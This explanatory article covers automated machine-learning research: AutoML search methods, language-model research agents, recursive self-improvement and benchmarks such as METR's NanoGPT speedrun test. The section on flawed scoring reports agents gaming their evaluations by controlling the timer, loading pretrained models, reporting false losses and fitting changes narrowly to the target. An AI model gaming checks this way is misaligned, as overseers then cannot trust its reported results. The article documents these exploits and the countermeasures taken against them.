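# Automated machine-learning research and its economic effects on the industries that use it

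## Levels of automation in improving a machine-learning system

Automated machine-learning research is the use of software to do what engineers do to improve machine-learning systems: choose settings, design models, write code, run experiments and decide which changes to keep. Companies first did parts of this work with automated machine learning (AutoML), software that searches a space of settings, features or designs defined by people. More recently they have turned to research agents, which are language models equipped with tools. An agent proposes a change, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next change.

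Software that speeds up research might also speed up economic growth and shift income between workers and firms, so the subject interests economists as well as engineers. Discussions often treat three claims as one: that software can improve machine-learning systems, that each improvement speeds up the next, and that the wider economy grows faster as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can automate all of its model tuning and still see its models improve at the same pace every year, and a burst of progress inside AI laboratories need not show up in national output.

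### A model that ranks videos

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Google, describes the model that orders the suggested videos on YouTube's watch page. The model receives information about a user and a list of candidate videos, and it estimates the long-term value of showing those videos in a given order. The estimate depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which are set by training. During training, software runs through logs of past sessions, measures how far the model's estimates are from what users did, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error, the measure of which is called the loss. Training this model usually takes hours.

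The configuration is everything that stays fixed during training. It includes the optimizer (the rule for how far and in which direction to move the weights at each step) and the architecture (the way the model's layers connect). It also includes the reward definition, a formula that combines clicks, watch time, survey answers and other signals into a single number the model learns to predict. A reward that counted only clicks would lead the model to favour videos that people open, whether or not they are glad they opened them.

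An engineer who wants to change the configuration first trains the changed model and scores it on held-out data, which are logs not used in training, so that memorizing the training logs doesn't improve the score. The score is a proxy metric, a quick and easy measurement that stands in for the outcome the operator cares about. Loss on held-out data is an adequate proxy for testing a new optimizer or architecture, but not a new reward, because changing the reward also changes what the loss measures. Clicks alone are easier to predict than clicks and satisfaction together, so a model trained only on clicks has a lower loss even though it may well rank videos worse. To test a new reward, the YouTube system uses other proxies, such as how well the model's predictions match long watches.

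Promising changes then go to a live test, or A/B test. Randomly chosen users get the changed model and the rest keep the old one, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. The effects are tiny. When Wang and colleagues replaced one standard optimizer, Adagrad, with another, RMSprop, a YouTube-wide metric rose by 0.06%, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.09%. A later change that made training faster had no detectable effect on the same metric (−0.01%, with an interval from −0.05% to 0.03%). Distinguishing such a small gain from no effect takes a great many users, and user satisfaction becomes measurable only over days or weeks.

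### The two-level problem

All this amounts to one optimization problem nested inside another. Write θ for the weights, Φ for the configuration, D for the training logs and L for the proxy loss. The inner problem is

θ⋆(Φ) = arg min over θ of L(D; θ, Φ)

In words: for a given configuration, find the weights with the lowest loss. The outer problem is

Φ⋆ = arg max over Φ of M(θ⋆(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

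M is the real goal, in this case long-term user satisfaction as measured by live metrics. G stands for costs such as training compute, and C is the most the operator will accept. The outer problem is to find the configuration whose trained model does best on M.

Software has always solved the inner problem, through training. The loss varies smoothly with the weights, so calculus gives a direction in which to move them. In the outer problem, nobody can take the derivative of user satisfaction with respect to a line of code, and measuring M properly even once requires a full training run and a live test, which still give a noisy result. Engineers have therefore worked on the outer problem with judgement and patience, and automating machine-learning research means automating this outer level.

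Most candidate configurations only ever get a proxy score, so a faster search will find more configurations that do well on the proxy and badly on M, as well as more good ones. For example, under a badly chosen reward, a change can improve the offline loss while users become less satisfied.

Neither equation specifies how to choose M, which is still mostly left to people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the AI company uses its own models in research, reports that the models match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remain far behind at choosing goals.

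### Four levels of automation

Automation can reach the following levels.

1. Software retrains the same configuration on new data. D changes and Φ does not.
2. Software searches for a better Φ within a space that people defined.
3. Research agents write new code and new objectives, and so reach configurations that nobody had listed.
4. The improved system makes the improver itself better.

A video ranker needs level one just to maintain its performance, since people keep uploading videos and their tastes change. This already involves a feedback loop, because the model's rankings shape what people watch, and what they watch becomes the next batch of training data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably have feedback loops of some kind and that AI has had them for a long time. The ranker's loop updates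 the model but does not improve the retraining process itself.

At level two, an engineer might specify a range of learning rates and a handful of layer types, then have a search algorithm try combinations. The algorithm may well find a combination that the engineer would never have tried, but it can only search the options the engineer specified.

The YouTube system works at level three. Its agents run on Google's Gemini language models. One agent queried the user logs and added a factor to the reward formula to reflect whether a user is actively engaging with the site. Another replaced a plain stack of layers with a design in which one path controls how much of another gets through. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the live results. This is a large step beyond choosing from a menu of settings, but the system improves a ranker, which cannot write code. The language model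 that proposes the changes stays the same however much the ranker improves.

Improvement compounds when each gain makes later gains faster or larger. Suppose agents find twenty changes a year, each worth 0.05% on some metric. The metric then rises by about 1% a year with hardly any human effort, which is worth having on a platform of that size. But the better ranker doesn't help the agents find twenty-five changes the next year, and they may find fewer once they have used up the easy ones. So a deployed model can keep improving automatically at any of the first three levels without compounding.

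Two features of the YouTube system blur this line. Its agents keep a journal of every configuration they have tried and its scores, which helps them propose better ones. In a trial on optimizer settings, agents with the full history reached an average normalized loss of −0.84, compared with 1.05 for agents with no history (lower is better). The agents also cut the ranker's training time by a factor of eight, which should make their own later trials faster. Neither effect seems able to repeat for long, because the journal mostly contains information about one ranker and faster training does not shorten the wait for a live result. A better ranker may also earn revenue that pays for more experiments, but this route is slower, and Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate, economic feedback loop.

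Level four requires recursive self-improvement, in which each new version of a system is better at optimizing the versions after it. *ReSI* (2026) takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the distinction between this and self-improvement by a fixed algorithm, which is not recursive.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI, describes the most direct attempt at this so far, in which one research agent rewrites the code of another. Their system, AIDE², starts from a simple agent that improves programs by trial and error. An outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent then works through a set of AI research tasks under a fixed dollar budget, and its grade is its average score on data it never sees. If the grade beats the best so far, the next round edits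 that version. The fixed budget prevents an agent from raising its grade just by spending more.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. These are a company's results about its own products, though the outside benchmarks make it hard to attribute them to overfitting.

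They show that software can build a better research agent. The main run could not show whether the better agent is also better at building agents, because the human-engineered agent proposed every rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test". They put an evolved agent in the outer role, proposing the rewrites, for three runs of 50 steps, and gave the human-engineered agent three runs from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The evolved agent got near its final level in about 20 steps rather than 40, but the team judged the comparison inconclusive with only three runs per agent, and more runs would have cost too much. In all of these runs, only the code around the language models changed.

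*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and separated bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers describe the bounded kind. AIDE² falls between the two because it rewrites part of the machinery but never changes its grading or its acceptance rule. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the survey covers only published work, and the laboratories with the most advanced systems publish selectively.

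### Recursive self-improvement, from Good to the present

The idea is much older than any of these systems. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one, and he expected an explosive development in science to follow. In his better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The last step is weak because, as Cunningham and colleagues object, each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, or some other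 scarce input may hold the process back. In either case, better designers would not produce an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s as an extension of Good's argument.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has come to cover very different things. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to model improvement, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for full autonomy. Anthropic uses it in the last sense, for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and added in June 2026 that "we are not there yet." That month Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic piece, distinguished in his newsletter between this "maximalist" version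 and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of the laboratories, as Cunningham (2026) records in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a less demanding definition, in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system from then on.

Whether recursive self-improvement exists yet depends largely on the definition. AIDE² meets the loosest of these definitions but falls well short of Anthropic's, since people built its outer agent, chose its tasks and supplied its language models. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase as a technical term. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They distinguish this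 from automatability, the point at which AI can make technical improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A laboratory could pass that point and still employ its researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. It could also replace all of them and still see progress slow down, if good ideas became scarce faster than its systems got better at finding them.

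## Automated search over model settings and architectures

An AutoML search starts from a list of the values that each setting, or hyperparameter, may take. For a small neural network, the list might allow a learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.0001 to 0.1, between 2 and 12 layers, and any of three optimizers. Ten hyperparameters with five values each give almost ten million configurations. Scoring each configuration takes a training run, so search methods differ mainly in how they allocate a limited number of runs.

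### Random search and Bayesian optimization

The simplest method, random search, picks configurations at random, trains a model with each, and keeps the one that scores best on held-out data. After 60 draws, the chance that at least one is among the best 5% of configurations is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, however many settings there are. The runs can also go in parallel, since none depends on another. The drawback is that random search doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later configurations.

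Bayesian optimization uses the scores from earlier trials to choose which configuration to try next. The software fits a surrogate model to those scores, which is a quick-to-compute statistical model that predicts the score of any untried configuration and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. An acquisition rule combines the prediction and the uncertainty into a single number for each candidate. The software runs the candidate with the highest number, adds the result to its records, refits the surrogate and repeats.

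A common acquisition rule is expected improvement. Let b be the lowest loss so far, and let the surrogate predict a loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ for some candidate. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the candidate will beat b, counting a worse result as zero:

EI = (b − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (b − μ)/σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose b is 0.300. A candidate that closely resembles the current best, with μ = 0.290 and σ = 0.005, has an expected improvement of 0.010. A candidate from a barely explored region, with μ = 0.310 and σ = 0.050, has an expected improvement of 0.015. The software tries the second candidate, even though it has a 58% chance of being worse than the current best, because it could be much better.

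*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) describes three established programs that differ in their surrogate. Spearmint uses Gaussian processes, which fit smooth curves through the known scores and give less certain predictions further from them. SMAC uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) estimates where in the space good and bad configurations tend to lie. These methods usually beat random search, but when there are many settings, the standard versions do only about as well as random search because a few hundred trials reveal little about so large a space.

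### Successive halving and population-based training

Stopping bad runs early also saves computing time. Successive halving trains many configurations briefly, drops the worst, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one remains. The original version dropped half each time, but dropping two thirds is now common. The schedule below starts with 81 configurations and measures training in epochs (passes through the training data).

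| Stage | Configurations | Epochs each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 epochs if every stage restarts training from scratch, and 297 if the surviving configurations continue from where they stopped. Training all 81 in full would take 6,561 epochs.

The saving depends on early scores predicting final ones. Li and colleagues describe each configuration's loss as staying within a band around its final value, and the band narrows as training continues. If two configurations will end at losses of 0.30 and 0.32, their order is only certain once each is within 0.01 of its final value. Early scores are therefore unreliable when training converges slowly or when the final results are close together. A typical example is a configuration with a low learning rate, which improves slowly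 and is dropped after one epoch because of its poor score, although it might have finished first.

Nobody knows in advance how long the first stage should be, so Li and colleagues proposed running successive halving several times with different first-stage lengths. With a maximum of 81 epochs, their algorithm, Hyperband, starts one round with 81 configurations at 1 epoch, and others with 34 at 3, 15 at 9, 8 at 27 and 5 at 81. The last round is random search with no early stopping, which protects against misleading early scores. In their experiments, Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian methods. On longer runs it can fall behind them, as *DEHB* (2021) points out, because it draws configurations at random without using earlier results. Later methods use a surrogate to choose the candidates and early stopping to thin them out.

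Population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, changes settings during training. It trains perhaps 20 models side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of each of the worst models with those of one of the best, then alters the copied settings slightly and continues training. This produces both a trained model and a schedule of settings, such as a learning rate that starts high and falls, which no search over fixed values could have found. Like successive halving, it favours settings that help early and can discard ones that would have worked better later. Waymo, the self-driving company, has used both this method and architecture search.

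### Neural architecture search

The search can also cover the layers of a neural network and the connections between them. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) breaks the problem down into a search space, a search method and a way of estimating performance.

An entire network has too many parts to search directly, so researchers usually search over designs for a small block that the network repeats. One standard search space for language models consists of blocks with eight nodes and operations such as tanh and the identity function. If each node takes its input from one earlier point in the block and applies one of four operations, there are 8! × 4^8 possible blocks, or about 2.6 billion.

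Search methods include random sampling; evolution, which makes small changes to good architectures; and reinforcement learning, which trains a second network to propose architectures and rewards it when they score well. Gradient-based methods replace each choice with a weighted blend of all the options, so that gradient descent can adjust the blend's weights along with the network's.

Most of the computation in early searches went to estimating how well each candidate would perform. The first systems trained every candidate in full, which took thousands of GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day). Weight sharing then cut the computation for a search to roughly what it takes to train a single network. All candidates share one set of weights, so the software can score a new architecture without training it, though less accurately.

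Li and Talwalkar tested whether elaborate search methods deserved the credit they had been given for good results. They ran random search with early stopping, using about as much computing power as DARTS, a leading gradient-based method. On a standard language-modelling benchmark, random search reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 56.4, against a published 56.3 for ENAS, a leading method based on reinforcement learning. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, its error was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS still beat random search on both, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested, because those had given random search only a few trials or had trained every candidate in full. When Li and Talwalkar added weight sharing, random search set a new record on the language benchmark and came close to DARTS on the images.

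The researchers had developed the early-stopping method themselves, which gave them a stake in the result, but they published all the code and random seeds needed to check it. None of the 12 architecture-search papers they examined from major conferences had done so. Most of those papers reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single search.

### Why the winning score is too high

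The best score from a long search usually overstates how good the winning configuration is. Suppose that 100 configurations all have a true accuracy of 90%, and that each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, roughly what a held-out set of 3,600 cases would produce. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to be about 91.25% accurate, 1.25 points too high, purely because of noise. This excess grows slowly with the number of trials, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 trials to 3.2 for 1,000.

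Fresh test data correct the estimate. The winner's luck on the cases used in the search doesn't carry over to new cases, so its score on them will average 90%. This works only if the new data play no part in the choice. Scoring ten finalists on the test set and keeping the best adds another round to the search. In practice the configurations usually share one held-out set, so their errors tend to rise and fall together, and the winner's score is inflated less than it would be with independent noise.

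Noise can also lead the search to the wrong configuration, which a fresh test set will reveal but not correct. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs to look for "overtuning", where the search replaces its current best configuration with one that scores better on the held-out data but is actually worse. They excluded the runs where tuning brought almost no gain on test data, about 38.5% of the total. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended with a configuration worse than the first one tried.

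Overtuning was more common with small datasets and flexible models. Repeated cross-validation was the most reliable remedy that Schneider and colleagues found. It splits the data into, say, five parts, trains the model five times with a different part held out each time, and then repeats the procedure with new splits. Averaging the scores reduces the noise, but repeating a five-part split five times requires 25 training runs per configuration. Overtuning was slightly more likely with Bayesian optimization than with random search, but the resulting losses were smaller.

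### AutoML, pretrained models and agents on the same tasks

Most companies keep their data in tables, with a row for each customer or transaction, and AutoML has been most useful on this kind of data. AutoGluon, a widely used system, trains a fixed portfolio of models from several families and combines their predictions. It now competes with pretrained tabular models, which learn from huge numbers of artificial tables. Such a model takes in a new table's labelled rows and predicts the unlabelled ones in a single pass, with no training on that table, so there is much less to tune.

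*TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches with language-model agents on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a public benchmark. The ratings below work like chess ratings. A default random forest scores 1000, and a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four.

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees), tuned and combined | 1360 |
| LightGBM (decision trees), tuned and combined | 1420 |
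| Coding agent, free to train any model except TabFM | 1469 |
| AutoGluon 1.3, four hours | 1490 |
| AutoGluon 1.5, "extreme" setting | 1668 |
| TabFM, pretrained, default settings | 1785 |
| TabFM+, with generic extra features | 1856 |
| TabFM-Auto, an agent preparing data for TabFM | 1980 |

The free coding agent and TabFM-Auto both used Gemini 3.8 Flash as their language model, and each had six hours per dataset. The agent did slightly worse than an older version of AutoGluon when it built models from scratch. It did far better when it kept the pretrained model unchanged and worked only on the model's input data and predictions. With a different agent and language model, TabFM-Auto reached a score of 2013.

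TabFM is Google's own model and most of the team work there, so the result needs independent confirmation. The set-up also favours TabFM-Auto in two ways. First, Fu and colleagues ran each search on the training data of one split but scored the result on all the splits, and the other splits' test rows overlap with that training data. TabFM-Auto still came first on the original split's test data. Second, the agents could use the unlabelled test rows to build features, for example by counting how often an employee's role appears in the whole table. A bank that scores applications one at a time could not do this, because it doesn't have a table of future cases.

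Classical algorithms such as TPE and SMAC remain hard to beat at tuning neural networks. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods, each given 24 hours on one GPU to improve the training of a small language model. The starting configuration scored about 0.991 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. With a fixed list of 14 settings, TPE reached 0.9768 and SMAC 0.9778, while a language-model agent choosing from the same list barely improved on the start, at 0.9904. Two other language-model methods ran out of memory and crashed in 48% and 61% of trials, compared with 11% for TPE. Random search crashed in 56%, so the failure history in the language models' prompts seems to have helped them little.

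Agents did better when they could edit the training code directly. With Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, code editing reached 0.9770, which is within run-to-run variation of TPE. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which an evolutionary algorithm (CMA-ES) proposed most of the configurations and Opus revised about 30% of them. When a smaller language model controlled 80% of trials, the hybrid did worse than the algorithm alone. The study covers one task with three runs per method, and it leaves out the language models' inference time. Code editing worked much better with Opus 4.6 than with a mid-sized open model, so newer models may already have overtaken TPE.

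In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026), an agent read a model's code and wrote alternatives for its parts, such as new ways of scaling the inputs, and TPE then searched over the combinations. The agent ran once per type of model, for about $10, without access to the datasets. Across 45 datasets, the larger space improved results by an average of 0.6%. On four of the datasets, the team also tried an agent that edited the model directly and kept whatever raised the score. This cost $20 to $50 per dataset and gave results 0.1% worse than ordinary tuning, whereas searching the agent-written space gave results 1.3% better with the same number of trials. The researchers attribute the difference to the direct agent returning to a few familiar techniques and testing one change at a time. The breadth of the space mattered because no combination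 of parts was best on more than one of the 18 datasets they examined.

Agents have a clearer advantage on tasks that don't fit an AutoML system's expected format. *iML* (2026) reports that its code-writing agents won medals in 45% of tasks on a benchmark of past data-science competitions, against 40% for AutoGluon. That lead is modest, and the developers were testing their own system. On a second benchmark, iML scored 0.69 on a task with several labels per item, while most of the other systems produced nothing usable.

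In all of these comparisons except the last, language models did best when they supplied ideas while a search algorithm or a pretrained model did the numerical work. Language models contain information about the world that no algorithm can infer from a list of scores, but they are poor at keeping track of hundreds of trials.

### The limits of a written search space

An AutoML system can only return a configuration that its search space allows, however efficient the search. One TabArena dataset records the noise made by an aircraft wing section, with columns for sound frequency, air speed and several lengths. The standard way to combine these in aerodynamics is the Strouhal number, which is frequency times length divided by speed. An agent in the TabFM-Auto study recognised the column names and added this and related quantities, and the prediction error fell from 1.073 to 0.888. An AutoML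 system could have added the Strouhal number only if someone had already included formulas of that form in its search space.

People can widen the search space, but a wider space takes more trials to explore and makes it more likely that an option will score best by chance. Sergazinov and colleagues saw no such harm with up to 61 alternative parts, but they warn that it could appear in larger spaces. Agents that write new code are partly free of the limits of a predefined space, because they can add options during the search.

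Agent-based search still takes its objective as given, even a poor one such as rewarding a video ranker only for clicks. TabFM-Auto's agents can rewrite every step of the data preparation, but they choose between versions using a cross-validation score that people specified. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 agent-based AutoML systems and found that the developers of all 23 judged them by performance on the final task. None tested whether the resulting models were robust to changed conditions or gave sound estimates of their own uncertainty. A model that predicts last year's data well but fails when customers change their behaviour could have passed all of those evaluations.

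## Language-model agents as machine-learning researchers

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into a research agent by connecting it to tools that open files, run commands and start training jobs, and by adding the tools' output to its prompt.

### The research loop

One round of an agent's work usually goes as follows.

1. The agent reads the current code, the log of earlier trials and their results.
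2. It proposes a change, ideally with a reason and a criterion for success.
3. It writes the change into the code or the training data.
4. It runs the new version, often on a small scale first to expose bugs.
5. A scoring program measures the result.
6. The agent records the change, the score and a diagnosis.
7. It keeps or discards the change and chooses a starting point for the next round.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent for post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The agent has to check how the target test presents its questions before it settles the format of its training examples. It filters out duplicates and leaked test questions, and does a short trial run before training in full. After scoring, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers and attributes the main failures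 to the data, the training or the prompt format, which narrows down what to change next.

Most cycles of training and evaluation don't produce an improvement that the agent keeps. In one set of runs, it kept seven improvements from 111 cycles. The agent's log matters because a run of many hours produces more text than fits in the model's prompt. Without the logging and planning tools, the agent completed only 30 cycles and kept two improvements, and its score on one base model fell from 32.6 to 24.1. However, an agent with none of the special tools scored higher, at 26.7. Either the scores are noisy or the tools depend on one another, so the log's own contribution can't be determined from this comparison.

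### Program search, overnight loops and automated papers

In evolutionary program search, software maintains a population of programs and their scores. It puts one or more good programs into a prompt, and a language model writes a variation. An evaluator runs the new program, which joins the population if it scores well. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, works this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) records that AlphaEvolve's developers reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. The method needs an evaluator that can grade large numbers of programs without human help.

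*The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at the Chinese company Baidu. Several agents first write a varied set of starting programs. The software groups similar programs and divides the groups among "islands", populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. In a single population, the descendants of one early success could soon crowd out all other programs, including any that would have overtaken it after more revisions.

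An overnight loop is much simpler. In *autoresearch* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model briefly, and keeps the edit if the score improves. It repeats this until its owner stops it. The code-editing agents that Ferreira and colleagues compared with TPE worked in much the same way. A person can easily follow what such an agent did, because each version differs from the last by one edit. But the loop can get stuck. If two changes help only together, it will probably discard the first before it tries the second.

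The second version of The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, generates a research idea, explores a branching tree of experiments and writes a paper on the findings. No program can reliably score a paper, so the developers submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers rated one above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that a language-research conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

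Acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. NeurIPS, another major conference, twice had two committees judge the same submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Generating a paper also costs little, so a developer can submit many and announce only those that are accepted.

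### Scores on post-training and data-science tasks

Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes a benchmark that gives an agent a small base model, one H100 GPU and ten hours to improve the model by any method, with no starter code or human help. The score averages results over four base models and seven tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and health. The base models score 7.5 before post-training, and their developers' official post-trained versions score 51.1. Yu and colleagues measured 23.2 for a plain agent running GPT-5.4 and 26.9 for the same model with their tools.

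More recent models have done better. AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026) listed a score of 36.6 for Kimi K3 in August, and LLM Stats lists 37.1 for MiniMax M3, an unverified figure from the developer. If these scores are comparable with the earlier ones, the best agents now achieve about two thirds of the gain that the companies' own teams did. Those teams were not limited to ten hours on one GPU, but some agents have had help. According to the public leaderboard, someone prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time ran out.

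MLE-Bench tests how well agents do applied machine learning, using 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. The score is the share of competitions in which the agent's entry would have earned a medal. Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Baidu's system reached 43.6% in between. Better models and better search procedures both contributed to the rise. The competitions are public, so some of the winning solutions may also have been in the models' training data.

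Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also cites the company's test of how much a model can speed up the training code for a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, and Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours for a four-fold speed-up. However, the agents started from inefficient code, whereas engineers at a leading laboratory have already removed most of the obvious waste from theirs.

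### METR's NanoGPT test

METR (2026) tested agents on code that people had already spent two years improving for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model has to reach a fixed loss on held-out web text, and contributors may change almost anything about how it trains. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

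METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records to estimate how much human labour this progress took. Together the six records made training 9.8% faster and took about 140 hours, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. Claude's estimates for the six records covered in the interviews were about 37% too low in total, so METR scaled up all its estimates and got 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. By this estimate, the whole speedrun would have taken some 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000. METR calls these figures highly uncertain and probably too low, because they leave out general reading and thinking, and the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contributors borrowed.

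The test compares agents with people through an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. If g(x) is the agent's percentage gain after spending x dollars, the horizon is the amount x⋆ at which

g(x⋆) = x⋆ / 2,500

The agent is a better buy than a person only below that amount. The definition works only if an agent's returns diminish faster than a person's, as they usually have in such tests.

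In July 2026 METR reported runs with six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model started from record 78, set in March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. It had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and GPU time over five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR then reran each reported improvement more than 40 times.

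GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no progress at all. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, which is what one or two typical human contributions achieve. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
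| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' gains are the same in every row. Only the price of the human alternative changes.

Some of the agents' ideas were good. GPT-5.5 studied the timings in its own logs and rewrote the code that feeds text to the GPUs. The contest's maintainer called this change the "coolest one" of the batch. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps. Most of the other changes adjusted settings, and the maintainer thought they would be less useful for other models.

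An agent that finds a 1% gain for less than a person would charge may not find another at the same price. The agents' progress flattened as spending rose, whereas the human cost of a 1% gain stayed roughly constant while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so further spending brings little once they have found those.

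The test may underestimate agents in several ways. GPU time made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, and METR believes a more economical set-up would have spent much less, though it doubts this would have raised the maximum gain. The human estimate covers only labour, although the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. Record 78 already included some improvements by agents, which left fewer for the tested models to find. By April 2026 contributors had credited four recent records to AI agents, according to an earlier note by METR (2026). The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that its agents worked alone, whereas most researchers use agents as assistants.

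### How agents exploit flawed scoring

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring changes will keep one that exploits a scoring mistake as readily as one that improves the model. Agents tried several such exploits in early versions of METR's test. In a speedrun, the score is training time, so an agent that controls the clock can get a record without training any faster. It could also load an already trained model or report a false loss.

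METR responded by moving the clock and the scoring code into files that the agents could not edit. The new code checked that the model was untrained when the clock started and calculated the loss itself from the model's raw predictions. The agents then found subtler shortcuts, such as stopping training at the first moment the loss touched the target, or no longer updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. Both save time in the contest but would be of little use elsewhere, because they are so closely fitted to its exact target. By the maintainer's estimate, only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting, which reduces the gains from 1.5% and 1% to roughly 0.9% and 0.5%.

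Repeating the measurement doesn't solve this problem. A lucky score tends to disappear on a second run, but an exploit works every time because the flaw is in the scoring. A longer search also gives the agent more chances to come across a flaw. Developers can block the agent's access to the scoring code, test the final version under conditions not used in the search, and have someone read the changes.

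Scores can also be too high because a model has seen the answers. In trial runs that started from a much older record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to later human records. METR left those runs out of its results and began the main test at record 78, because none of the models showed knowledge of later records.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

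Much research lacks the clear measure of success that a speedrun has, so Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked some of the original authors to review the results. One question concerned the personas that language models can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data going into a pretrained tabular model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and more for GPUs.

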